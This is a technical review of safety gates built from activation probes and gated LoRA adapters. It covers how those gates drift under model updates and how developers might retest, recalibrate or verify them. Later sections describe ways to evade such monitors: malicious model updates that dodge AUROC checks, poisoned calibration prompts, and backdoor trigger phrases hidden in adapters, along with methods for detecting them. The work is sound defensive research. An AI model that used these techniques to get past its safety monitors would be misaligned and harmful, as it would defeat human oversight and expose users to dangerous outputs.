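Each probe was a linear classifier on hidden states averaged over the prompt. Shire and Kim trained it on a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts, at the layer where it best ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They froze the probe and threshold, replaced the base model with a publicly released update, and scored the same test prompts again. They tried 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

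The table shows five of them. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one.

| Update | False positives multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
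| OLMo 2 7B, between two stages of chat training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service with 10 million benign queries a day, that increase would raise daily false activations from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. The multiplier is higher than the ratio of the two rates because it is an average of ratios over many splits of the prompts.

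The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In those 10, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed these changes. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network gave similar results.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. The other nine comparisons mostly replaced one chat model with another. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

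### Why the ranking can survive

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33. An update could then have these effects:

| Benign scores after the update | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 1% |
| mean rises to 1 | 9% |
| standard deviation rises to 1.3 | 4% |
| both | 15% |

If the update shifts and stretches the harmful scores in the same way, the ranking of prompts does not change, and neither does AUROC.

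Real updates behaved much like this. Shire and Kim had predicted that a uniform shift would explain the new false-positive rates, but it did not. Estimates that also allowed the spread to change were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 later comparisons, compared with 73.0% for a shift alone. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed substantially, 77.3% of the estimates that allowed both changes were that close, compared with 40.9% for a shift alone.

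Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target when they trained on general instructions and 21 times its target when they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The error, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers, was five to six times as large for the safety data. A second safety dataset had similar effects, but it contained some of the test prompts. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side the probe treats as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run.

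Shire and Kim had expected longer fine-tuning to do more damage, but the damage was greatest after 25 steps in every case, so even a brief update needs retesting. Of the 107 predictions they recorded, usually before the results existed, 69 held, 32 failed or were unsupported, and six had no clear outcome. Most of the predictions that failed outright had overestimated the size of an effect.

### When the ranking fails too

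Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much more damage to rankings. Duan trained linear probes on two models for four tasks, including detecting personal information and harmful requests, then froze the probes and measured their AUROC after quantizing the models (storing the weights with fewer bits) or fine-tuning them.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
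|---|---|---|
| quantization | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA trained on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Personal-information probes were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference from Shire and Kim's results. Duan tested six fixed layers, whereas Shire and Kim's main results use the best layer for each model. Shire and Kim also saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106 at other layers. The studies also used different models, data and tasks, and Shire and Kim regard the difference as unexplained.

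Even in Duan's cases, the updated hidden states usually still contained the information, and retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues describe a worse failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They simulated an update by disturbing a safety classifier's inputs by the equivalent of about one degree of rotation. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing and can't be fixed by changing the threshold, but average confidence fell by only 14%. The result shows that a gate's confidence is a poor warning sign, though not that real updates cause this failure.

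### What recalibration repairs

When only the threshold has drifted, fixing it takes little work. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with each updated model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them reached it. In all nine comparisons where they tried this, the false-positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target.

Recalibration doesn't restore the old detection rate. After the base-to-chat Mistral update, the recalibrated probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update and 79.1% at the drifted threshold. A developer who worries more about missing weapons requests than about needless refusals might keep some of the extra leakage.

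If the ranking has fallen, the developer can retrain the gate or try to realign the hidden states. To realign them, the developer runs the same unlabeled prompts through both models and fits a matrix that maps the new states back to the old ones, so that the old probe can read them. Duan found that in all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half the lost AUROC or raised it above 0.70. The developer still needs to check the gate's threshold after realignment. When Shire and Kim realigned their probes, one way of fitting the matrix left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13 of the 27.

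Another option is a gate that depends less on the exact coordinates of the hidden states. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each state by its distances from the hidden states of a fixed set of reference prompts. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this kept the average AUROC loss below five points in every setting they tested. A variant with local reference points increased the loss on a 7-billion-parameter model.

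### Quantization and rounding

Duan's results suggest that quantization rarely harms a gate's ranking, and Bakker and Louizos found average changes of less than half a point on the 7-billion-parameter model. Neither result shows that the old threshold still works after quantization. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) shows how a threshold can fail under another kind of compression, which removed half the units in parts of a video model that predicts car crashes. AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.75, but the scores bunched together, and accuracy at the old threshold (averaged over crash and no-crash videos) fell from 71% to 58%. A new threshold raised it to 68%.

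Quantization can also disable the adapter even when its gate works correctly. Rounding can erase a merged adapter's small changes, as in the earlier bfloat16 example, and a 4-bit format rounds far more coarsely. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) reports that merging an adapter into 4-bit weights left only 18% of its effect on the model's next-word scores. Keeping the adapter separate avoided the problem and added 42 megabytes and no measurable delay. Serving programs keep adapters separate for this reason, according to *EpiLoRA* (2026).

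General quality tests don't reliably reveal such failures. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) identifies ten cases in which a quantized model kept acceptable quality scores although its refusals had degraded. Four standard probes also failed to single out these cases, so the developer has to test refusals directly.

Smaller numerical changes, such as a different batch size, affect gates mostly by changing the generated text. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained probes under one combination of batch size and number format and ran them under others. Only 0.076% of decisions changed when the probes read the end of the prompt. When they read generated text, the figure was at most 0.15% if both runs had produced the same tokens and 12.9% if the tokens differed. A gate like CLEAR's, which scores the prompt, should therefore be less sensitive to these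 changes than one that scores the answer as it is generated.

The changes went both ways about equally often, so they would not noticeably raise the overall leakage rate. But at 10 million queries a day, 0.076% is 7,600 changed decisions, which makes it harder to reproduce a particular answer. Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, so the figures for a safety gate could differ. Gates that compare a query with stored examples are probably more affected, because in bfloat16 about 5% of a state's ten nearest neighbors changed with the batch size.

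### When the traffic changes

Leakage can rise without any change to the software. In the earlier example, near misses made up 1% of traffic and total leakage was about 0.15%. If a news story about poisonings raised the share of near misses to 5%, total leakage would rise to about 0.55%.

An adapter can also fail on new kinds of benign request that its training didn't cover. *Palette* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters that relax a model's refusals in one subject for authorized professionals, such as vaccine researchers. Each adapter also trains on examples from other subjects, where it should do nothing. When these examples left out disinformation, an adapter for hate speech also weakened refusals of disinformation requests. Leaving out less closely related subjects usually had no effect.

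If an operator keeps adjusting the threshold as traffic changes so that the gate always opens on the same share of queries, the gate will miss more targeted requests when their share rises, because the threshold rises with it. Shire and Kim tested a version of this method that carried the old threshold's rank among recent queries over to the updated model. It caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts when they rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, and no more than 7% when they reached 25%. Recalibrating on stored benign prompts avoids this if they still resemble real benign traffic.

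### One adapter changes what another gate reads

All the adapters in a model add to the same stream of hidden states. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains that when one component of an adapter activates, it alters the states that every later adapter reads. A gate that passed its tests in isolation can therefore make different decisions when another adapter is active. Duan's figures for separate LoRAs are a direct measure of this effect, since the probes were fixed and only the adapter was new. Shire and Kim's fine-tuning results suggest that safety adapters are especially likely to disrupt a gate that detects harmful requests.

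Adapters can also interfere with each other. In *Brainstacks*, Abu Ayyash (2026) trained sets of adapters for chat, code, medicine and mathematics on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. With all of them active, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on chat rose from 0.853 to 1.778, though each set still worked as before when it ran alone. That result was with null-space projection, which was used to keep the sets apart but helped only a little, as the chat loss without it was 1.839. A 12-billion-parameter model with ten sets active responded to a request to reverse a string of text by discussing mathematical permutations.

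Adapters can be combined without severe interference. When Tan and colleagues added together their adapters for hate speech and disinformation, refusals fell to 7% and 12% on those subjects and stayed largely intact elsewhere. *LoRA on the Go* (2025), which weights up to 20 adapters by their relevance to each input, also found that interference was not a dominant effect. But its evidence is about task performance and doesn't show that unrelated adapters were inactive.

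A developer can prevent other adapters from changing a gate's value for a given prompt by computing that value in an extra first pass with every adapter off, as CLEAR does for its single adapter. Abu Ayyash's router works this way too, and *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) describes the same precaution. *FiLoRA* (2026) computes its gates from the instruction text alone, which has the same effect. But gates computed in these ways can't react to an answer that becomes dangerous halfway through, and in a long conversation the prompt may include text generated earlier with an adapter on.

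A protected gate also doesn't stop active adapters from interfering with one another. Ten adapters can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, so developers will probably have to test the common ones and forbid the rest.

### Deliberate manipulation

An adversary may want to keep a safety gate closed on a dangerous request, or to open a gate on a harmless one so that other users get worse answers. Average-case tests don't bound how often either attack succeeds. Three million clean queries can show that leaks are rare in ordinary traffic, but an adversary can search for a single input that fools the gate and use it repeatedly.

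Anthropic found that probes could outperform other classifiers against attacks not designed to defeat probes. It warned that probes might do worse against attacks aimed at them, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. A detector's input also affects how well it works. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that when Anthropic switched to a single classifier for both prompts and answers, the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries.

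The supplier of a model update may have more power than any user. Shire and Kim simulated a supplier who wanted the probe to miss one category of harm. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either an AUROC check or a check on the estimated false-positive rate. This refuted Shire and Kim's prediction that no single attacker could evade both checks. A secret set of 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category did reveal all three attempts, but Shire and Kim designed that defense after seeing the attack and did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

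The stored benign prompts need protection too. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten of them determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim corrupted 1% of the set, the recalibrated probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Developers can create a similar problem by accident if they train a model using its own gate's score. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that training against a frozen probe moved the hidden states across the probe's boundary but left the answers largely harmful. A developer who trains this way therefore needs an independent test of the model's behavior.

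### Retesting, pinning and monitoring

Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. A leakage check can count activations on stored benign prompts. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this count detected 93.6% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, whereas an AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria detected 1.9%. A thousand prompts are enough for a 1% target, but a gate meant to open on 0.1% of benign traffic would open on only about one of them. With 20,000 prompts, it would open on about 20, so a doubling would be clear. Checking for missed activations also requires labeled targeted prompts, which take more work to collect.

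Pinning versions means keeping the base model, adapters, gate and threshold fixed, and changing them only as a set. The set should also include the configuration file and prompt format. The Mistral update that halved detection also changed two configuration settings, and Shire and Kim could not separate the effect of those settings from that of the new weights. Khatri recommends recording the batch size and number format as well. Pinning delays improvements and security fixes, and it may be impossible if an outside company hosts the model and retires old versions.

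Monitoring the activation rate takes little effort and quickly reveals large shifts. If a gate normally opens on 1% of queries, 10,000 queries produce about 100 activations, give or take 10, so a rise to 200 stands out. The operator still has to find out whether the gate or the traffic changed.

Missed activations are much harder to see this way. In the earlier example of 10 million daily queries, the gate opened on 95 targeted queries and about 10,000 benign ones. If it stopped opening on targeted queries altogether, daily activations would fall by 95, which is within normal variation. Regularly sending known targeted prompts through the live system would expose the failure.

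### Choosing a safe default

The gate's decision may also be unreliable because its score is close to the threshold, its software has failed, or its version doesn't match the base model's. The operator needs to decide in advance whether the adapter should be on or off in these cases, based on whether wrongly turning it on or wrongly leaving it off would do more harm.

| Adapter's purpose | If wrongly off | If wrongly on | Usual default |
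|---|---|---|---|
| refuse weapons requests | dangerous answer | needless refusal or worse answer | on |
| suppress private information | disclosure | missing or worse answer | on |
| relax refusals for authorized experts | expert gets a refusal | dangerous answer to someone else | off |
| correct a minor fact | old error remains | false statement in an unrelated answer | off |
| add audio to a search model | poor audio search | new vectors don't match stored ones | off |

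An adapter that relaxes refusals should be off by default, whereas one that adds refusals should be on. Tan and colleagues' chemistry adapter cut refusals of specialist chemistry questions from 96.4% to 7.2%, and refusals of biology questions also fell, from 93.3% to 75.2%. The researchers rely on the provider to verify a user's credentials before loading an adapter, so a failed check should leave the adapter off.

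Defaulting to "on" can reduce performance for as long as the uncertainty lasts. In CLEAR's experiments, the always-on safety LoRA lowered the Llama model's score on grade-school mathematics by 8.3 points, and that loss would affect every user until someone repaired the gate. A slower second classifier can limit the loss by examining only the queries with borderline scores. It helps less when the gate assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, as in Sahoo and colleagues' simulation, so the operator should also apply the default whenever a version check fails, whatever the gate's score. After an unexpected model update, that would mean turning the weapons-refusal adapter on and the expert-access adapter off, even if both use the same detector.

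## What can be proved about a gate

A safe default limits the damage when a gate fails. A proof could rule the failure out, but the claim that needs proving has two parts:

1. When the gate is closed, the adapter has no effect.
2. The gate is closed on every benign input.

The adapted model matches the base model on all benign traffic if a closed gate leaves the base model's output unchanged and the gate stays closed on all of that traffic. The first condition concerns only the software, so a developer can settle it without considering what the inputs mean. Tonmoy and colleagues established exact preservation this way, by inspecting the code path and comparing outputs bit by bit.

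The second part covers an unlimited set of inputs, so a proof needs a formal definition of that set. For an audio adapter, "benign" means "contains no audio tokens", which a program can check. For a safety adapter, it means something like "doesn't ask for dangerous help", and nobody has a formal definition of that. A developer who had one could use it as the gate. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) describe the same obstacle for classifiers that flag harmful prompts. They say that no natural rule about strings of words separates harmful prompts from the rest.

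Researchers therefore prove results about substitutes for "every benign input", such as a region of hidden states or a random draw from recent traffic. A proof's value depends largely on how well the substitute matches real benign requests.

### Bounding a soft gate

A sigmoid gate never closes completely, so "no effect" has to become "an effect below some limit". The limit for a single layer, stated without proof at the start, follows from the singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. Rotations don't change a vector's length, so only the stretch factors, called singular values, can. If σ is the largest singular value of BA, then

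‖g·BAh‖ = g‖BAh‖ ≤ gσ‖h‖

With g = 0.05, σ = 2 and a hidden state h of length 10, the adapter can change the layer's output by at most 0.05 × 2 × 10 = 1. The change is that large only if h points along the direction that BA stretches most.

A developer can compute σ from the finished adapter. The length of h is often limited too, because many models normalize vectors before multiplying them by most of their weight matrices. A common normalization method gives a vector with 4,096 entries a length of 64, before a learned rescaling. The developer would still have to prove any limit on g below 1.

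The formula also assumes one gate for the whole adapter. In a design like DISeL, where each component has its own gate, two components that cancel when their gates are equal might stop cancelling when the gates differ, so BA could be zero while the adapter still changes the output. A safe limit on the size of that change is the product of the largest gate value, the largest singular value of A, the largest singular value of B, and the length of h.

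The limits become much weaker when a model has many layers. Suppose each adapted layer adds a change of at most 1, and each layer multiplies any change it receives by at most L. After 32 layers, the limit on the total change is 1 + L + L² + … + L³¹.

| L | Limit after 32 layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 1.1 | 201 |
| 2 | 4.3 billion |

If the hidden states have a length of about 10, even a limit of 201 on the change rules out almost nothing. The actual change is usually far smaller, because a change that leaves one layer rarely points in the direction that the next layer enlarges most, but a proof has to cover the case where it does.

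Since a learned gate will sometimes be wrong, it helps to limit what the adapter can do when the gate is fully open. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes how to construct the update so that every singular value stays below a chosen limit throughout training. With a limit of 0.1, a fully open gate and a hidden state of length 10, the change is at most 1 × 0.1 × 10 = 1. This is the same bound as before, but it no longer depends on the gate.

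The cap also limits the adapter on targeted inputs, so it suits an adapter that adds a little caution to answers better than one that has to replace them entirely. However, small changes in many layers can still add up to a large one.

### Regions where the gate's decision can't change

For the second part of the claim, a developer can try to prove that a gate stays closed throughout a region of hidden states. Suppose the gate opens when a score s(h) exceeds a threshold τ. A Lipschitz constant for the score is a number L such that moving h by a distance r changes the score by at most Lr. If s(h) is below τ, the gate must stay closed for every state within a distance of

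r = (τ − s(h)) / L

For a linear score, w · h + c, the smallest valid L is the length of w. If the score is −3, the threshold is 0 and w has length 0.5, the radius is 6.

If the gate is a small neural network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, multiplying together the largest singular value of each weight matrix gives a valid L, though it is often much larger than necessary. For two matrices whose largest singular values are 4 and 3, L = 12, which reduces the radius to 0.25.

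Memory-based gates are simpler, because moving a query by r changes its distance to any stored key by at most r. A query at distance 1.5 from a key with radius 1 can move any distance less than 0.5, in any direction, without matching that key.

Kezins and colleagues use boxes instead of balls. A box gives a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate of the hidden state. A linear score is a sum with one term per coordinate, so its highest value in the box is

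c + Σ max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

For example, let w = (2, −1) and c = −4, with the first coordinate between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 3. The highest score is 2 − 1 − 4 = −3, so a gate with a threshold of 0 is closed everywhere in the box. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates, so it is practical even for a large model.

Kezins and colleagues applied the reverse of this test to three classifiers of toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew boxes around the hidden states of 10,000 harmful prompts and checked whether the classifier would flag every point inside, and every box failed. Empty space in the boxes was not the only reason, because some of the harmful prompts used to build them scored below 0.1, far under the classifiers' thresholds. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful prompts in an ordinary test, but that result is consistent with a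 miss rate of up to about 3%.

The boxes also described harmful prompts poorly. On Llama, a single box built from 9,900 harmful prompts contained only 23% of new ones. Kezins and colleagues obtained a weaker certificate by fitting bell-shaped distributions to the harmful states and calculating the share of each above the threshold. At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures are exact for the fitted distributions, but real prompts may be distributed differently.

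Benign traffic would probably be even harder to enclose, because it includes every subject except the targeted one. A box big enough to hold it would likely contain targeted states too. These proofs also cover only the last step, from hidden state to score, so they don't establish which prompts produce a hidden state inside the region.

### Closeness and meaning

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they are supposed to represent. Most points near a sentence's vector correspond to no sentence, whereas in image recognition every point near a picture is another picture. A tiny ball around the vector is easy to verify but may contain no other sentence, and enlarging it to include more rewordings makes verification harder.

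A region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. In one of their examples, a system must recognize when users ask whether they are talking to a human. A language model prompted to rephrase such a question produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If a verified region contained both sentences, the proof would guarantee that the system treats them alike and so gets one of them wrong.

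The same thing can happen with a gate. In the earlier example of corrected facts, the question about Portsmouth was closer to the stored key than a paraphrase of the Pittsburgh question was. A certified radius proves that the gate makes the same decision throughout a region, but that decision could be wrong for some of the sentences in that region.

Casadio and colleagues generated several rewordings of a sentence and enclosed them in a box rotated to fit. These regions were easier to verify than balls and contained more unseen rewordings. A developer could build regions around benign prompts in the same way, although each would cover only variations of the prompts used to build it.

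### Local patches with proofs

For some smaller networks, researchers have built corrections and proved that both parts of the claim hold for them. These networks use only ReLU activations between linear layers. Such a network divides its inputs into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region its output is a linear function plus a constant.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use this structure in a method called REASSURE. Given an input that produces a wrong answer, REASSURE finds the region around it and computes the smallest linear correction, p(x), that makes the output acceptable throughout that region. It then adds a patch to the network's output:

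patch(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·s(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·s(x) − K)

The gate s(x) is a small ReLU network that equals 1 inside the region and falls to exactly 0 across a thin margin outside it. K is a constant at least as large as |p(x)| ever gets. Where s is 1, the K terms cancel and the patch equals p(x). Where s is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive input, so the patch is 0.

Suppose the input is a single number, the faulty region runs from 0 to 1, the correction is −0.5, K is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1 wide.

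| x | s(x) | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1.05 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1.1 or more | 0 | 0 |

Fu and Li prove that, with a thin enough margin, the network's output stays exactly the same in every region that doesn't touch the repaired one. The output may change slightly in neighboring regions, but any region that met the specification before still meets it. The proof is possible because "benign" is formally defined as outside the faulty region and its margin.

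In a test on a network with about 3,000 parameters that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions in about 2.5 seconds. None of 79 regions that were correct beforehand became incorrect.

An earlier method, from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), guarantees that the listed errors are fixed but not that other outputs stay the same. It uses one copy of the network to decide which ReLUs are active and another to compute the values. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the second copy, so a standard optimization method can find the smallest weight change that fixes the errors. When Fu and Li tested this method on the collision network, up to 8% of the previously correct regions became incorrect, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to between 83% and 90%.

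REASSURE works only on ReLU networks, and the earlier method's proofs for whole regions also require the network to be piecewise linear. Language models are not piecewise linear, because attention multiplies hidden states together and uses an exponential function, and many models also use smooth activations.

Large inputs are a problem even for ReLU networks. For an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late hidden layer, because defining the region on pixels would have taken too many constraints. The guarantee then applies to hidden states, and an image that looks nothing like the faulty one may have a hidden state in the repaired region. A gate that reads a language model's hidden states has the same weakness. In the image classifier, 50 repairs lowered accuracy on a separate set of images slightly, from 83.1% to 81.3%.

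### Verifying transformers

To prove something about prompts, a verifier has to follow a whole set of inputs through the transformer to the gate. Most tools calculate a range that is certain to contain each intermediate number. These ranges grow too wide because the calculation ignores relationships between the numbers. If x is between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms separately gives a range of −2 to 2. Attention is especially difficult because it multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers and then makes each token's weight depend on every token's score.

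Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call neural network verification an open problem. The annual competition's benchmarks give a rough idea of the size of network these tools can handle. One of its transformer benchmarks has two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. An 8-billion-parameter language model is more than 100,000 times as large.

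*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes these models in more detail. They have two and three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalization step with a different one. For each of 200 images, a tool has 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. The designers left out images that a basic method could easily verify, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample.

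Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) verified text models at a somewhat larger scale in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, using sentiment classifiers of up to six layers. They searched for the greatest distance that one word's vector could move without changing the label. On six-layer models trained on film reviews, an existing method took an average of 11 seconds per task. The most precise version of their method took 974 seconds and in the best cases certified a distance 3.6 times as great. They acknowledge that the certified region may contain few meaningful words.

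Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, remove one source of imprecision in handling softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Given a range for each score, they calculate the exact worst case of a weighted sum of softmax outputs. They prove that for K tokens, checking K + 1 combinations of the ranges' endpoints is enough, instead of all 2ᴷ. On small attention models, their verifier took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 268 to 395 seconds for a search that repeatedly splits the problem into smaller ones. In one setting, it also certified more cases than the search did, 62.5% compared with 50.0%.

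The results were more modest on a complete transformer block that classified pictures of clothing. With pixel changes of up to 0.02, the new method certified 14.0% of images and a standard one 5.6%, although the classifier labeled 70.8% of them correctly. Some of the remaining imprecision comes from treating the attention scores as independent, which can combine worst cases that no single input produces together.

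For small sets of text prompts, a developer could test the gate on every variant, because the number of possible tokens is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 20-token prompt has about 2 million variants that differ in one token. Running the gate on all of them would establish exactly where it opens. Changing two tokens gives about 2 trillion variants, which is too many to test. Most variants would also be nonsense, and a few might be targeted requests.

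Rounding also complicates proofs, which usually assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because the old allowance for rounding could let one tool "disprove" a property that another had correctly proved. A developer who proves that a gate's score stays below its threshold should leave a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

Verification tools may improve quickly. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build the runner-up in the 2026 competition in two months. For now, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out, guarantees for large language models cover things such as a program wrapped around the model or its average behavior on a distribution of prompts, rather than the network's worst case.

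### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

A developer who can't prove that a gate stays closed on every benign input can still limit how often it opens on average. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a method for setting the gate's threshold so that this average provably stays within a chosen limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the gate works, so it holds for models of any size.

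The developer draws n benign prompts at random from real traffic and records the gate's score on each. Let k(λ) be the number of these prompts that score above a threshold λ, and let α be the highest acceptable leakage rate. In the form given by *CARE* (2026), which uses the method to limit false statements in medical summaries, the rule is to choose the lowest λ for which

(k(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

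The 1 added to the count allows for the gate opening on the next prompt. With 9,999 stored prompts and a target of 0.1%, k can be at most 9, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

If the next benign prompt comes from the same traffic, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 10,000. The gate opens only if the score ranks in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. For a target of one in a million, the developer would need at least 999,999 stored prompts.

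This argument requires the stored prompts and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any outcome. This condition holds for independent draws from unchanging traffic, but fails if a news story changes what people ask about or if an attacker chooses the next prompt after studying the gate. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may violate the assumption.

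Filtering can violate it too, as *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains. If a first check that takes little compute sends only suspicious prompts to the gate, a threshold based on all prompts has no guarantee for the prompts the gate receives. The developer should apply the same check to the stored prompts before setting the threshold.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that it averages over both the choice of stored prompts and the new prompt. A particular set of 9,999 stored prompts may contain unusually few difficult cases, which makes the threshold too low. In the example, the true leakage rate will be above 0.1% about 46% of the time and above 0.157% about 5% of the time. A developer who wants at least 95% confidence that their threshold meets the target should allow four openings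 among the stored prompts instead of nine. That is close to the upper limits calculated earlier for tests with few or no leaks.

The guarantee also applies only to the average across different kinds of request, so most of the leaks may occur on near misses, such as medical questions about poisons. To protect such groups, the developer can calculate a threshold for each group from its own prompts and use the highest one. This requires enough prompts from each group and may cause the gate to miss more of the targeted requests.

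The original method can also limit harms other than the gate opening, provided that raising the threshold never increases the harm on any prompt. Damage to the final answer may not meet this condition. With a token-by-token gate, a higher threshold might turn the adapter on halfway through an answer instead of at the start, and the result could be worse than an answer written entirely with or without the adapter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees to cases like this and to choosing several settings at once, such as a threshold and an adapter strength.

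However low the average is, a particular input may still open the gate every time. Ordinary users might never type that input, but someone who had hidden a trigger in the adapter would know it.

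## Hidden triggers in adapters from other people

Many developers download adapters instead of training their own. Public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). An adapter from a stranger may contain a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a safety adapter might make a model refuse every weapons request except those that include a certain phrase.

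Leakage tests can't distinguish a backdoored adapter from a sound one, because neither changes the model's output on benign inputs. If one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor and both kinds always pass the test, an adapter that passes still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a backdoor. A bigger test hardly helps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, so even 3 million ordinary queries are very unlikely to include the one an attacker picked at random.

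An examiner can't treat all conditional behavior as suspicious either. A sound gated adapter is designed to act only on certain inputs, and any chat model switches to Spanish when asked. The examiner needs other evidence, which could come from the adapter's weights, the model's hidden states while the adapter runs, or a search for the trigger.

### Statistics of the weights

A backdoor that links a trigger to one fixed response may concentrate the adapter's update, BA, in a few directions, which would be visible in its singular values. For example, if one adapter has singular values of 8, 1 and 1 and another has 4, 3 and 3, the largest value is 80% of the total in the first adapter and 40% in the second.

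Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five such statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. Each classifier then correctly labeled all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 of each kind.

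With only 50 clean adapters per family, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 5.8%. On a site with 100,000 clean adapters, that could mean up to 5,800 false alarms. The test adapters also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a new kind. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it might be able to spread the update over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

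The broadest evidence comes from *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper that appeared at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It introduced a benchmark of 13,300 adapters covering several base models, training methods and published attacks. A classifier trained on the adapters' weights to detect hidden triggers was right about 99% of the time for adapters that sort text into categories and 100% of the time for those that generate text. It also worked on types of attack and adapter ranks that were absent from its training data.

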